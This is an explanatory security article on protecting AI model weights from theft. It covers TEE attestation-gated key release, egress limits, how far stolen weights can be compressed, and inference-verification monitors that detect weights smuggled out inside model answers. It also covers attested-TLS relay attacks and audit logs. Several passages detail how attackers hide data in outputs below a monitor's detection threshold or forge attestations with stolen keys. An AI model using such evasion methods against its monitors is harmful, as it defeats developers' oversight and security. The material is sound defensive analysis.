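A careful second reviewer can also miss a compromised build step. Both approvers see the same source code and the same hash from one build machine, and neither can tell from the hash what that machine added. The second approver therefore needs a separate, reproducible build for comparison, made on a machine the first approver doesn't control.

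Finally, the developer needs an emergency procedure. If all 50 servers fail at night and the second approver doesn't answer, the developer will want someone to be able to restore the service alone. An insider can abuse this procedure by waiting for such a failure or causing one. The emergency account should therefore be able to restart approved images but not approve new ones or edit the policy.

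## Once an attacker can read the weights, what slows their removal?

The size of the weights is the main thing that slows their removal. Whether the attacker broke into the guest or is an insider with access to the files, they have to move 1 TB of data to a computer of their own. The developer can slow this transfer with an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave a machine or network in a given time. The limit doesn't depend on the gate, so it slows an attacker with a valid key just as much as one who found unencrypted weights on a training cluster.

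*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text with language models, gives the principle that if only 10 GB leaves a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB. The developer can therefore limit theft without knowing how the attacker got in or what route the data took out. Limiting outbound data suits weights better than most secrets, because a thief can sell the first few megabytes of a customer database but can do little with a small part of a model.

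### How long 1 TB takes

At 1 Gbit/s, sending the example's 8×10<sup>12</sup> bits takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 10 Mbit/s it takes 9.3 days, and at 1 Mbit/s about 93 days. The table compares these times with those for an attacker who controls all 50 servers, and for one who first compresses the weights to 125 GB (one bit per parameter).

| Limit per server | 1 TB, one server | 1 TB, 50 servers | 125 GB, one server | 125 GB, 50 servers |
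|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 2.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 4.4 hours | 28 hours | 33 minutes |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 44 hours | 12 days | 5.6 hours |

Every server holds a complete copy of the weights, so each of the 50 servers can send a different fiftieth. They also run the same image, so a bug that lets an attacker into one server probably works on all of them. A limit of 1 Mbit/s per server then gives the developer less than two days to notice. The limit should therefore apply to the total that leaves the facility, and a developer with several facilities has to add up their limits.

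The limit on outbound traffic also has to be enforced outside the guest, so that an intruder with full privileges inside the guest cannot lift it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written for the highest of RAND's security levels, calls for hardware that physically caps outbound traffic from the area holding the weights. The organization sets the cap according to the model's size, and the cap holds even if nobody notices the theft.

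A network limit does not slow someone who can carry a disk out of the building. A portable drive that writes 1 GB per second can copy the whole model in 17 minutes. On a customer's premises, the customer also runs the network equipment, so the developer cannot rely on a limit there.

### How far the weights can shrink

Operators routinely compress weights to make inference cheaper, but the compressed model has to run fast. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used to create it. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%.

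The paper calls this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. The gain would be smaller in the example, because the weights already take up only 8 bits per parameter and compressing them to one bit would make them eight times smaller.

A larger model, Qwen2-7B, lost much more, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter. It still lost five points at 3 bits. Brown and colleagues used only 50 million tokens to repair it, so more training might have recovered some of the loss. They also suggest that Llama-3-70B could shrink 160-fold, but they based this figure on how closely the compressed weights match the originals and did not fully test what the compressed model could still do.

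The results come from small models, and someone who steals a frontier model presumably wants its full ability. Eightfold compression of the example's weights is therefore unproven, though a cautious defender would plan for it. Halving the weights to 4 bits per parameter is much less speculative, since Brown and colleagues note that operators already serve models at that level.

To estimate what compression does for a thief, they combined it with the risk of discovery:

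T = M × c / (E × N × s)

T is the number of days the theft takes, M is the model's size in bits, and c is the fraction left after compression. Each of the attacker's N accounts receives E bits per day, and a share s of that traffic can carry stolen data. If the defender has a probability p of noticing the theft on any one day, the attacker succeeds with probability (1 − p)<sup>T</sup>.

Brown and colleagues assumed a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, 200,000 attacker accounts that receive only text, s = 0.1 and p = 0.1%. The formula then gives 6,000 days to steal the uncompressed model, with a 0.25% chance of success. If the thief compresses it 32-fold, the theft takes 188 days and succeeds 83% of the time. That much compression would also make the model less capable. At a similar level, the small Qwen model's MMLU score dropped to 48.4%.

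The calculation assumes that the chance of discovery is the same each day, however much data the attacker sends. A real defender would probably notice a fast theft sooner, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. Without monitoring, tightening the limit also gains the developer little, because the attacker can simply take longer to send the weights.

Changing the weights themselves is another possible defense, but training a model to resist compression raised the cost of compressing it by only 3% to 10%. A watermark doesn't slow the theft, but it could help the developer trace a copy that turns up later. It stores 128 bits in the weights to record where and when a copy was in use, takes a tenth of a second to compute, and remained readable after further training. Nobody has tested it against a thief who tries to remove it.

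### What developers say about their limits

In May 2025, Anthropic described its use of egress limits and called its controls "preliminary". Its systems were to block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested a theft. In the longer term, it aimed to set limits so low that a thief would struggle to copy out the weights before being noticed, even after compromising much of the company's network. Anthropic also found that introducing limits forced it to work out which data was leaving its systems and why.

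In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed egress limits first among its notable protections for weights, but claimed only that they make stealing multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable" and gave no rate. It repeated this wording in April. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of the next report, egress limits were still among the ten listed controls. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which, so outsiders cannot tell how complete the limits are.

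Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. This closes connections that a server doesn't need and complements a limit on the ones it does.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends a similar arrangement, in which applications reach the model only through a narrow interface with defenses against exfiltration. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't establish which limits Google applies to its own models.

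### Why a service cannot close the channel

A developer can block every connection except the one that carries answers to users. Suppose each server in the example writes 10,000 tokens per second for all its users together, at four bytes per token. The 50 servers then need 16 Mbit/s for text alone. An attacker who could use all of that capacity would need 5.8 days to remove 1 TB. If only a tenth could carry stolen data, as Brown and colleagues assume, removal would take 58 days, or about a week if the weights were first compressed eightfold.

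Images and video require far more data than text. Brown and colleagues estimate that a user who reads ten pages of text a day receives 240,000 bits, while a single image takes 12 million and half an hour of video takes 9 billion. A limit high enough to allow video would therefore barely slow the theft of weights. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images and sound, so that a tight limit can apply to the text sent between them.

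Developers can also reduce how much data has to leave the protected area. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or processing results inside the protected area and releasing only the conclusion. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that text compresses much better than weights, so a developer who compresses answers can lower the limit on outgoing data by more than a thief can offset by compressing the model. It also proposes that the most capable models give only very short answers to a weaker model, which then writes the full text for the user. These measures reduce speed or quality, and too strict a limit would interrupt service for paying customers.

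### Checking whether the model wrote the answer

The developer can also check whether the model would have produced the outgoing answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a check for an inference server that an attacker fully controls.

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the server picks one with the help of random numbers generated from a starting value, the seed. Anyone who repeats the process with the same weights, prompt and seed should get nearly the same answer. Small differences remain because accelerators round numbers differently depending on, for example, how many requests they handle at once. The check works as follows:

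1. A gateway outside the inference server logs every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate verification server picks some of the answers at random and runs them through a trusted copy of the model.
3. It calculates how plausible each token is for that seed, and the security team examines large deviations.

Verifying answers takes less computing time than writing them, because the server can process a finished answer in one pass instead of token by token. Verification also needs only a small sample. If 1% of messages carry stolen data, checking 460 messages gives a 99% chance of including at least one that does. Checking 12,460 gives the same chance of including at least 100, and is about 0.0025% of the daily traffic for a service that sends 500 million messages a day.

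Rinberg and colleagues tested the check on two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from a public collection of chats. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker trying to pass the check could use less than 0.5% of the information in the answers to carry stolen weights, which slows the theft by a factor of more than 200. The 0.5% figure is an upper bound that counts every choice the verifier would accept, so a real attacker would probably achieve less. The paper gives two different false-alarm rates. The abstract puts the rate below 10<sup>-2</sup>, or 1%, while the list of contributions gives 10<sup>-2</sup>%, which is a hundred times lower.

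In the paper's example, a 1 TB model and "1000Gb" of traffic a day, the slowdown lengthens the theft from about one day to more than 200. These times are right only if "Gb" means gigabytes, because 1000 gigabits is 125 GB, and at that rate even an unhindered theft would take eight days. Another calculation in the paper assumes 1 TB of text a day, which also fits gigabytes. If the thief first compresses the weights to 125 GB, the 200 days fall to 25.

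The bound holds only under demanding assumptions. The attacker must have no way to get data out except through the model's answers, so the bound doesn't cover side channels or stolen disks. The log must be complete and tamper-proof, and the attacker must be unable to predict which answers the verifier will pick or to influence the seed. Rinberg and colleagues also tested only ordinary token-by-token generation. Many services speed this up by having a smaller model draft the text, which can give an attacker more room to hide data in the answers.

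The verification server must also be trustworthy. It needs its own readable copy of the weights, which makes it another target. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running it in a TEE and limiting its output to little more than its verdicts. The gate could then release the key to it as it would to any other approved guest.

Finally, the check limits only attackers who want to go unnoticed. An attacker who sends the weights as fast as possible will set off an alarm but may finish before anyone responds. The developer can prevent this by holding back answers until the verifier approves them, which delays every user, or by combining the check with an egress limit.

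### Collecting evidence over many answers

A patient attacker can keep each answer's deviations small enough to pass as rounding differences. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) therefore add up the evidence across answers. Their monitor first measures how often honest answers deviate, then updates a running score after each answer and raises an alarm once the score reaches 200. The score's design keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, however long the monitor runs.

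The tests used 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each of four models. When the attacker did not know the seed, the monitor detected every stream after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model. An attacker who knew the seed was much harder to detect. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor detected every stream at 0.026 stolen bits per token, after a median of 85 answers, but only 5.6% of streams at 0.010 bits. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it detected no streams at any tested rate, up to 0.030 bits per token. Honest answers from that model deviated more widely, so the attacker's deviations were harder to distinguish from them.

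No honest stream set off the monitor, but an alarm based on Rinberg and colleagues' classification of tokens went off on nearly every honest stream and entirely missed the attacker who lacked the seed. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine suspicious tokens, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues chose to sound the alarm at the first dangerous one. Still, it shows that a usable alarm needs more than a good score for each token.

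The false-alarm guarantee holds only if honest traffic stays similar to the calibration traffic. If users start asking different kinds of questions or the developer updates the inference software, the monitor may need recalibrating.

The rates at which an attacker can send data undetected are still very low for bulk theft. At 0.030 bits per token and 500,000 tokens per second across all 50 servers, sending the example's full weights would take about 17 years. Sending the compressed weights would take about two years, and by then a newer model would probably have replaced this one.

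### Copying the model through its answers

None of these measures stops a customer who asks ordinary questions and trains another model on the answers. This technique, called distillation, requires neither the weights nor a key, so gating key release does not prevent it. US security agencies warned about it in September 2026. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts such an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and they noticeably improve the copy at tasks such as coding or hacking. At 40 kB each, 10,000 transcripts come to 400 MB, far too little for an egress limit to matter. Anthropic now shortens or paraphrases much of the reasoning that its Fable 5 model shows to customers. When Anthropic tested this defense by training models on real transcripts, it clearly reduced the models' gains in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes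 the defenses as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate circumvention. A distilled model usually performs well below the original, so stealing the weights remains worthwhile, and Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as other ways of copying a model are blocked.

### Stealing the key instead of the weights

An egress limit that delays the weights for months does not protect the data key, whose 256 bits take about a quarter of a millisecond to send at 1 Mbit/s. Checking the answers doesn't help much either. At the undetected rate of 0.030 bits per token, an attacker can send the key in about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. Even an attack that the monitor detects may succeed first. On Qwen3-32B, the attacker without the seed sent 0.18 bits per token, enough to send a key in about four answers of average length, but the monitor raised the alarm after nine. Ortega-Fernandez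 and colleagues warn that limits on bulk theft do not protect small secrets.

A thief who has the key and a copy of the ciphertext can decrypt the weights on any computer, without an attestation or another key release. The thief might get the key from a guest or through a side channel, and the 1 TB of ciphertext from cloud storage or a host's disk, where the egress limit may be looser or absent. Pattern Labs and Anthropic are willing to protect stored ciphertext less strictly than the TEE, which is reasonable only while the key stays secret.

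The developer should apply the same egress limit to the storage as to the servers, and let only the hosts that load the model read the files. Anthropic's list of controls includes a related measure that blocks writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter. These measures don't keep the encrypted weights from a host administrator, who needs them on the server's disks to start the model.

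That is another reason for the guest to erase the key once it has loaded the weights. If it does, a guest that runs for three weeks holds the key only for the 200 seconds of loading, or about 0.01% of its running time.

If the developer suspects that someone has stolen the data key, it has to encrypt the weights again under a new data key and delete the old files. Replacing only the key-encryption key would leave the data key and the ciphertext unchanged. Re-encrypting 1 TB takes only minutes, so the developer could do it routinely. The stolen key would not open the new files, but it would still open any old ciphertext the thief has already copied. Giving each server its own data key would limit the damage further, since a key taken from one server would not open the files of the other 49. However, the developer would have to store 50 differently encrypted copies, which take up 50 TB instead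 of 1 TB.

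## What is gained by restricting where decryption happens?

Attestation-gated key release reduces the number of machines that can decrypt the weights and the number of people who can use them to do so. Without the gate, a thief who has the encrypted files and a password can decrypt them on any computer. With it, the thief has to compromise a machine that meets the release policy or gain control of the policy. However, the gate restricts the kind of machine, not its location, so an approved guest can run on the thief's own premises unless the developer adds a further check.

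### The same servers with and without the gate

Suppose the developer in the example had built the service without the gate. The stored weights would still be encrypted, but the 50 servers would run ordinary virtual machines. Each would get the data key from a key service by presenting a password stored in a file on its disk. The table compares this arrangement with the gated one, in which the policy accepts only guests in a TEE.

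| Attack path | Without the gate | With the gate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen copy of the encrypted files | The thief needs the password or the data key | The password is no use, so the thief needs the data key | Made harder |
| Stolen backup of a server's disk | Holds the ciphertext and the password | Holds only ciphertext | Closed |
| Stolen backup of plaintext weights | Readable | Readable | Unchanged |
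| Host administrator reading memory | A memory dump contains the weights | A memory dump contains ciphertext, so the administrator needs a hardware flaw or a side channel | Made harder |
| Stolen service password | Obtains the key from any computer | The service also demands an attestation | Closed |
| Intruder in the guest | Reads the weights | Reads the weights | Unchanged |
| Malicious image that nobody approved | Receives the key if it has the password | The service rejects its measurement | Closed |
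| Approved image with a flaw or hidden code | Receives the key | Receives the key | Unchanged |
| Physical access to a server | Disks and memory reveal the password and the weights | The attacker needs an interposer or similar equipment | Made harder |
| Editor of the release policy | Whoever runs the key service can issue a new password | The editor can admit any machine | Unchanged |

With attestation-gated key release, a password alone is no longer enough to get the decryption key. This is a considerable gain, because passwords end up in backups, logs and code repositories. The attack on LiteLLM in October 2026 began with a key that the company had accidentally published and never revoked.

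The gate also keeps server, host and backup administrators from handling a secret that unlocks the weights, because one program passes the key to another. Without the gate, any of these administrators who can open the password file can decrypt the model.

The entry for host administrators is the most disputed. NVIDIA says its architecture stops administrators from reading guest memory. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, concludes that the technology is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. The two positions are compatible, because an administrator can do more than read memory. ANSSI describes hosts that send a guest unexpected interrupts to change what its program does next, and hosts that run a guest one instruction at a time to observe its behavior. The agency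 advises customers who distrust their cloud provider to choose another one or use their own hardware.

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, aims to make attacks through the platform no longer economically or logically viable, according to the definition that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote. This is closer to making attacks harder than to ruling them out. The goal is harder to reach when the secret is more valuable. An attack that costs $50,000 in labor and equipment may not be worthwhile for one hospital's records, but it is cheap for a model that cost $100 million to train.

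### Withdrawing approval

If the developer stops trusting an image, it can delete that image's measurement from the release policy, and the key release service will refuse any later guest that presents that measurement. The change does not affect guests that already have the key, because they no longer need the service.

Withdrawing approval by deleting a measurement changes neither the key nor the ciphertext, so a key that someone has already taken still works. It also does nothing about encrypted weights that a thief has already copied. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of thieves who "harvest now, decrypt later" by copying encrypted weights and waiting for someone to steal the key or break the cipher.

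Restricting where decryption happens can still limit a theft in progress. Suppose the outsider who broke into a server on day ten sends the weights out at an egress limit of 10 Mbit/s. By day twelve, 216 GB have left, or about 22% of the model. If the developer withdraws the image that day and the operator shuts the server down, the server can load the model again only with a repaired image. The outsider keeps the weights already sent but cannot use the same flaw to break in again. If the limit had been 1 Gbit/s, the whole model would have left within about two hours on day ten.

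### Keeping the service offline between loads

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest connecting the key-release service only when a guest needs to load a model. This helps against every attack that involves requesting the key, because the request fails if the service is offline. It doesn't matter whether the attacker has a forged attestation, an old image whose measurement is still on the list, or control of a running guest. If the developer connects the service for one hour a week, it is reachable about 0.6% of the time.

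An attacker can wait for that hour, but the developer expects only 50 requests from 50 servers and could configure the service to stop releasing keys after the fiftieth. If the attacker obtained one of those releases, one server would be left without its model, and someone would notice.

Much depends on whether a person or an automated process connects the service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic allow for either. If the service comes online automatically after a server crash, a host administrator can bring it online at will by cutting the server's power. If a person has to approve the connection, they can first ask why the server crashed.

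An offline service also cannot check guests every hour, so a developer who wants both measures needs a separate service that runs the hourly checks and holds no keys to the weights.

### Attestation does not identify a place

The Unmitigated Risk blog post *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t*, by a security practitioner who uses the technology in production, points out that an attestation does not prove where a machine is or who has physical access to it. The hardware signs a statement about the processor, its firmware and the measured software, none of which changes if someone moves the server to another country.

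A thief who has copied the ciphertext could buy a server with a suitable processor, run the approved image on it at home and request the key from the service. If the policy checks only measurements and the authenticity of the hardware, the service will release the key. The TEE prevents the thief from reading the weights immediately, but the thief owns the server and has unlimited time to attack it with an interposer. Requiring a password or a known network address as well as the attestation would keep out a thief who has neither.

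### Connections that end at the wrong machine

In 2026, researchers showed that a client can check a genuine attestation and still send its data to an attacker. The problem lies in attested TLS, which adds attestation to TLS, the standard protocol for encrypted connections. Many systems check the attestation during the handshake, the opening exchange in which both sides agree on encryption keys. National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* describes the flaw in Cocos AI, a confidential-computing system for AI. The attack has four stages:

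1. The attacker extracts the short-lived private key that a genuine guest uses in the handshake. This takes physical access, a side channel or a similar flaw in the processor.
2. When a client tries to connect to the guest, the attacker answers in its place and obtains an attestation from the genuine guest.
3. The attacker passes the attestation on and uses the stolen private key to complete the handshake.
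4. The client finds a valid attestation with a matching key and sends its data to the attacker.

The attestation is tied to the guest's key but not to the connection, so the client cannot tell the two machines apart. The flaw affected versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on AMD and Intel processors, and no patch existed when the database published the entry on March 26, 2026.

Other systems have the same weakness. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Bu and colleagues, 2026) used ProVerif, a program that searches security protocols for possible attacks, to examine seven ways of tying an attestation to a handshake. None of the seven prevented the relay. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists Meta's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast as affected. Edgeless Systems published its own security notice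 in July.

Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake rather than during it. The attestation can then include a value that both sides derive from that connection's secrets. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, a message from the attack's discoverers to the internet's main standards body, attributes the relay's success to the lack of such a value.

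The flaw's severity score is 7.5 out of 10. Sardar and colleagues compare this with TEE.fail, which has no entry in the database, and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest parts of confidential computing. The comparison is unconvincing. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their threat models, so the missing entry is little evidence of how dangerous TEE.fail is. The relay also requires first extracting a private key from a guest, and TEE.fail is one way to do that.

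### Does the flaw affect key release?

The findings of Sardar and colleagues affect key release only partly. The researchers studied connections in which a server proves its identity to a client, and they make no claims about other arrangements. In the key release that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the roles are reversed, with the guest opening the connection and proving itself to the service.

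The most important feature of this design is that the service encrypts the data key to the guest's public key, so an attacker who only relays messages gains nothing. A system that sent the data key over an attested connection without this extra encryption could have the same flaw as Cocos AI. A developer who buys a finished product should therefore ask which method it uses.

An attacker who has extracted the guest's private key, as the Cocos AI attack requires, can also steal the data key despite the extra encryption. Changing the handshake would not prevent this theft.

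*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) distinguishes two ways an attacker can make a client send a secret to a receiver the attacker can read. The attacker can copy the receiving key out of a genuine guest, or use a live TEE that the client's policy accepts. For key release, that TEE could be in the thief's own server at home. Sardar (slides, July 2026) describes the core problem as binding an attestation to a server whose identity nobody has established. A key-release service that accepts any genuine processor has a similar problem, since it can verify what kind of machine is requesting the key but not whose machine it is.

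### Why one stolen signing key is enough

The key-release service checks only a signed message, not the guest itself. A thief who has extracted a signing key from a genuine processor can produce this message on an ordinary computer, using the measurement of an approved image, the nonce the service just issued and their own public key. If the policy requires no proof beyond the signature, the service encrypts the data key to the thief's public key, and the thief can decrypt the weights without a TEE.

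If the policy accepts every genuine processor of that type, including one in a server the thief bought secondhand, the gate is only as secure as the least protected processor of that type anywhere in the world. The manufacturer can revoke the stolen attestation key's certificate only after learning of the theft, and it may never learn of a theft carried out in the thief's home.

A leak of keys higher in the chain would be even more damaging. According to Unmitigated Risk, researchers extracted a root key for SGX from Intel's Gemini Lake processors in March 2026. Google had earlier found that AMD processors checked their microcode with a weak hash function, which allowed an attacker to load malicious microcode and undermine SEV-SNP. The post advises developers to assume that the hardware's keys will eventually fail, and to replace their own secrets often enough that a failure exposes only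 old ones.

### Accepting only registered processors

A developer can narrow the policy from a type of processor to individual ones. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes doing this with certificates:

1. The organization that manages a server reads the processor's unique number from evidence signed by the manufacturer.
2. It issues a certificate for that number, signed with its own key.
3. When a guest requests access, the verifier compares the number in the attestation with the one in the certificate.

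Restricting decryption to registered processors stops a thief who uses a signing key stolen from a secondhand server. The thief can sign any measurement with that key, but the manufacturer's certificate ties it to one processor, whose number the organization never registered. The organization can also revoke a server's certificate without waiting for the manufacturer.

In Sakurai's tests, the comparison added about 5 milliseconds to verifying a TDX attestation, which is trivial next to the 200 seconds it takes to load the model. Sakurai works for Acompany, which has published the tool. The tests for Arm's processors used an emulator, because no suitable hardware was available.

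Manufacturers offer similar methods with narrower scope. AMD can give a cloud provider its own signing keys, so that an attestation identifies the provider, but only for SEV-SNP and mainly for cloud companies. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let any owner vouch for its machines, but cover only SGX and TDX. Data Center Execution Assurance, another proposal, uses the server's TPM and reports 300 to 550 milliseconds for each statement the TPM signs.

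All these methods establish who has vouched for a machine, but none of them measures its location. If a technician carries a registered server out of the building, its certificate stays valid until someone revokes it. Sakurai excludes attackers with physical access to the organization's own servers.

Another open question Sardar and colleagues list is how a verifier obtains the legitimate processor numbers. A developer with 50 servers of its own can read the numbers during installation, but one that rents servers has to get them from the cloud provider and trust the provider's list.

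### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE published an open standard for key release on other people's infrastructure. A Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) is a signed file that accompanies a model, identifies its weights, and lists the approved measurements and the hardware evidence a machine must present. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

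WCM's exchange resembles the one that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, including the encryption of the key to the guest that requested it. WCM also requires both the model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key-release service, to sign the manifest, and the service accepts only a manifest it already has on record. These rules make it harder for one person to change the policy, provided that person cannot also change which manifest the service accepts.

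WCM also requires a guest to renew its authorization at set intervals. If the guest fails to renew, it must stop serving and erase its key. Siddique cautions that a program can record this change without erasing anything from memory. The guest also needs a reliable clock, since a guest that relies on the host for the time might never detect that its authorization has expired. Erasing the key does not remove the weights from the accelerators.

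*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) distinguishes what OPAQUE says it ran from what the public can test.

| | OPAQUE's own runs | Public demo and test suite |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | NVIDIA H100, and separate AMD and Intel servers at Microsoft and Google | Any ordinary computer |
| Attestation | From the hardware | Synthetic |
| Key | Sealed to the guest | A placeholder in the demo |
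| Accelerator signatures | Part of the exchange where the policy requires them | Not tested |

OPAQUE also reports that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. This helps show that the published source code matches the finished program, but it does not test the program's security.

In the public demo, the key-release service and the guest run inside one Python program. Siddique ran it with an approved measurement and received the placeholder key, then changed the measurement and received a refusal. The software passes all 91 cases in its test suite. These results show that the program applies its rules correctly to the evidence it receives. Developers still have to test, on the machines they intend to use, whether the hardware isolates the guest, whether the rules detect a forged accelerator attestation, and whether a real key arrives safely.

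Nobody can tell from a valid signature whether it was made by the processor or by a thief with an extracted key. Pogorelec reports that OPAQUE acknowledges this limit and refers to the research on physical attacks instead of claiming to have solved the problem. The limit affects WCM's main purpose. Siddique says "WCM protects the model from the customer", and a customer who runs the model on its own servers has the physical access these attacks require.

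### How outside assessments judge the gate

RAND's 2024 report recommends confidential computing strongly for its two highest security levels. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary, it sets three conditions:

- The TEE includes protection against physical attacks.
- The TEE itself generates and stores the key that encrypts the weights.
- The code in the TEE is specified in advance, audited and signed, and the audit confirms that the code does not leak the weights.

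A determined developer can meet the conditions on the key and the code. Current server processors do not meet the condition on physical attacks by themselves, so the developer must add guards and locks. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a page in a later security guide, sets no new conditions for the two levels. It lists Intel's and AMD's TEEs among available products and repeats a claim by Vaultody, a digital-asset custodian, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". TEE.fail and DDRop contradict that claim.

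In a June 2026 conference keynote, Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, called the technology "the control that protects the control" (Clinton, 2026). Clinton expects software to stop shipping with security bugs within two to five years, because developers will check all of it with models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. Defenders would then have a permanent advantage, but a leak of such a model's weights would turn it into a disadvantage overnight.

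The argument gives a reason to protect the weights, but it doesn't show how well confidential computing protects them. If the forecast is right, the same models could also remove the bugs that let intruders into a guest, a problem the gate does not address. Physical attacks and dishonest policy editors would still be threats.

ANSSI is more reserved. It recommends switching on confidential computing where available as a useful additional layer, but finds it "not sufficient on its own to secure an entire system". One of its reasons is that, as of October 2025, no cloud provider let customers verify every step by which a confidential virtual machine starts. The provider supplies the earliest software, and often nobody outside the company can review it. A release policy can include a measurement of that software, but the developer has to approve the software without knowing what it does. A developer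 using its own hardware can replace this software, though ANSSI warns that this takes expert knowledge.

The agency also points out that when the key-release service runs outside the cloud provider, new servers cannot load the model if either company has an outage or the connection between them fails.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security takes a similar view on digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run its systems without depending on foreign suppliers. Sardar and colleagues quote the office's spokesperson as saying that confidential computing alone cannot meet the requirements and does not remove the dependence on services such as key management. They cite this in support of their findings, although the spokesperson does not mention attested TLS in the quoted passage.

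Unmitigated Risk counts more than 50 published attacks on TEEs since 2017 but concludes that most users are safer with the technology than without it. An attacker who could once read a guest's memory by taking over the host now needs a side channel, an interposer or a stolen root key, all of which are much harder to obtain. The post also notes that the remaining weaknesses matter most against a well-funded attacker with privileged access to the infrastructure, even though confidential computing exists to stop that kind of attacker.

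## What does the audit trail show, and what does it miss?

The audit trail shows when the key-release service gave out the key, who asked for it and, on some services, which image was running. It doesn't record what happens to the weights afterwards. It can therefore expose a machine that should never have received the key, but not an intruder in a guest that received it legitimately.

### What a release record contains

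Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer key services that can require an attestation, but they log the request differently.

| | AWS (Nitro Enclaves) | Azure Key Vault | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Requester | Account and enclave | Account and network address | Account or mapped identity |
| Key | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurement | Image hash, sometimes more | No column for it | Only if the customer maps it into the identity |
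| Result | Error code on failure | Result and status code | Status |
| Full signed attestation | Not in the sample records | No column for it | Not in the decryption record |

Nitro Enclaves are Amazon's TEEs, which take over some of a server's processor cores and memory. The sample records in AWS's *How Amazon Nitro Enclaves uses Amazon KMS* list six measurements for each request, which identify the image, its kernel, its application, the server's assigned role, the server itself and the certificate that signed the image. The samples in AWS's *Logging API calls for the Nitro Enclaves with Amazon CloudTrail* contain only the enclave's identifier and the image hash, so a developer should check real entries before relying on the other five measurements. The identifier is useful by itself because it includes the server's ID, according to *No Nitro Enclave debug-mode attestation observed against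 this KMS key*, from the documentation of the security scanner Prowler.

An enclave has no accelerators, so the 50 servers in the example would need another form of attestation. AWS offers one for whole virtual machines, which uses different measurements. AWS's *Monitoring attested requests* says only that the logged information depends on the attestation method.

Microsoft lists every column of the audit table for Azure Key Vault, and none is for a measurement or an attestation. The contents of a general "Properties" column vary with the operation, but its description mentions only items such as the request's address and status code. A successful release implies that the evidence met the release policy, but if the policy allows seven images, these columns don't identify which one received the key.

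On Google Cloud, the attestation check usually happens one step earlier. According to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview*, a workload identity pool, which admits outside programs to a customer's account, often does this check. The guest exchanges its attestation result for a short-lived access token and uses that token to request decryption. Mitiga's *Who touched my GCP project* shows that Google logs the exchange and that the customer's mapping rules determine which identity appears in the log. In a sample attestation token from Google Cloud, the subject is the virtual machine's name and the image hash is a separate entry, so a mapping that copied only the subject would leave the image out of the log.

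AWS's sample log entries contain values copied from the attestation but not the signed document, so *Your LLM Runs in a Nitro Enclave. Who's Checking the Enclave?*, by Ruiz and Vílchez López, overstates what the log records when it says "full attestation context". The missing document matters if someone steals a signing key. Suppose a manufacturer learns in December that a thief extracted a processor's key in June, and revokes its certificate. A developer who had kept the signed attestations could find every key release that relied on that certificate. The copied values don't help, because a forged attestation contains the same values as a genuine one.

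A developer who runs the key-release service can keep the signed documents at almost no cost. At 50 releases a week and an assumed 10 kB each, they take up 26 MB a year.

### Counting releases

The developer in the example restarts each of the 50 servers once a week, and each guest requests the key once, when it starts, which adds 50 lines a week to the log. In that week, the servers hold decrypted weights for 50 × 168 = 8,400 server-hours, so the log has one line for every 168 server-hours in which someone could steal the weights.

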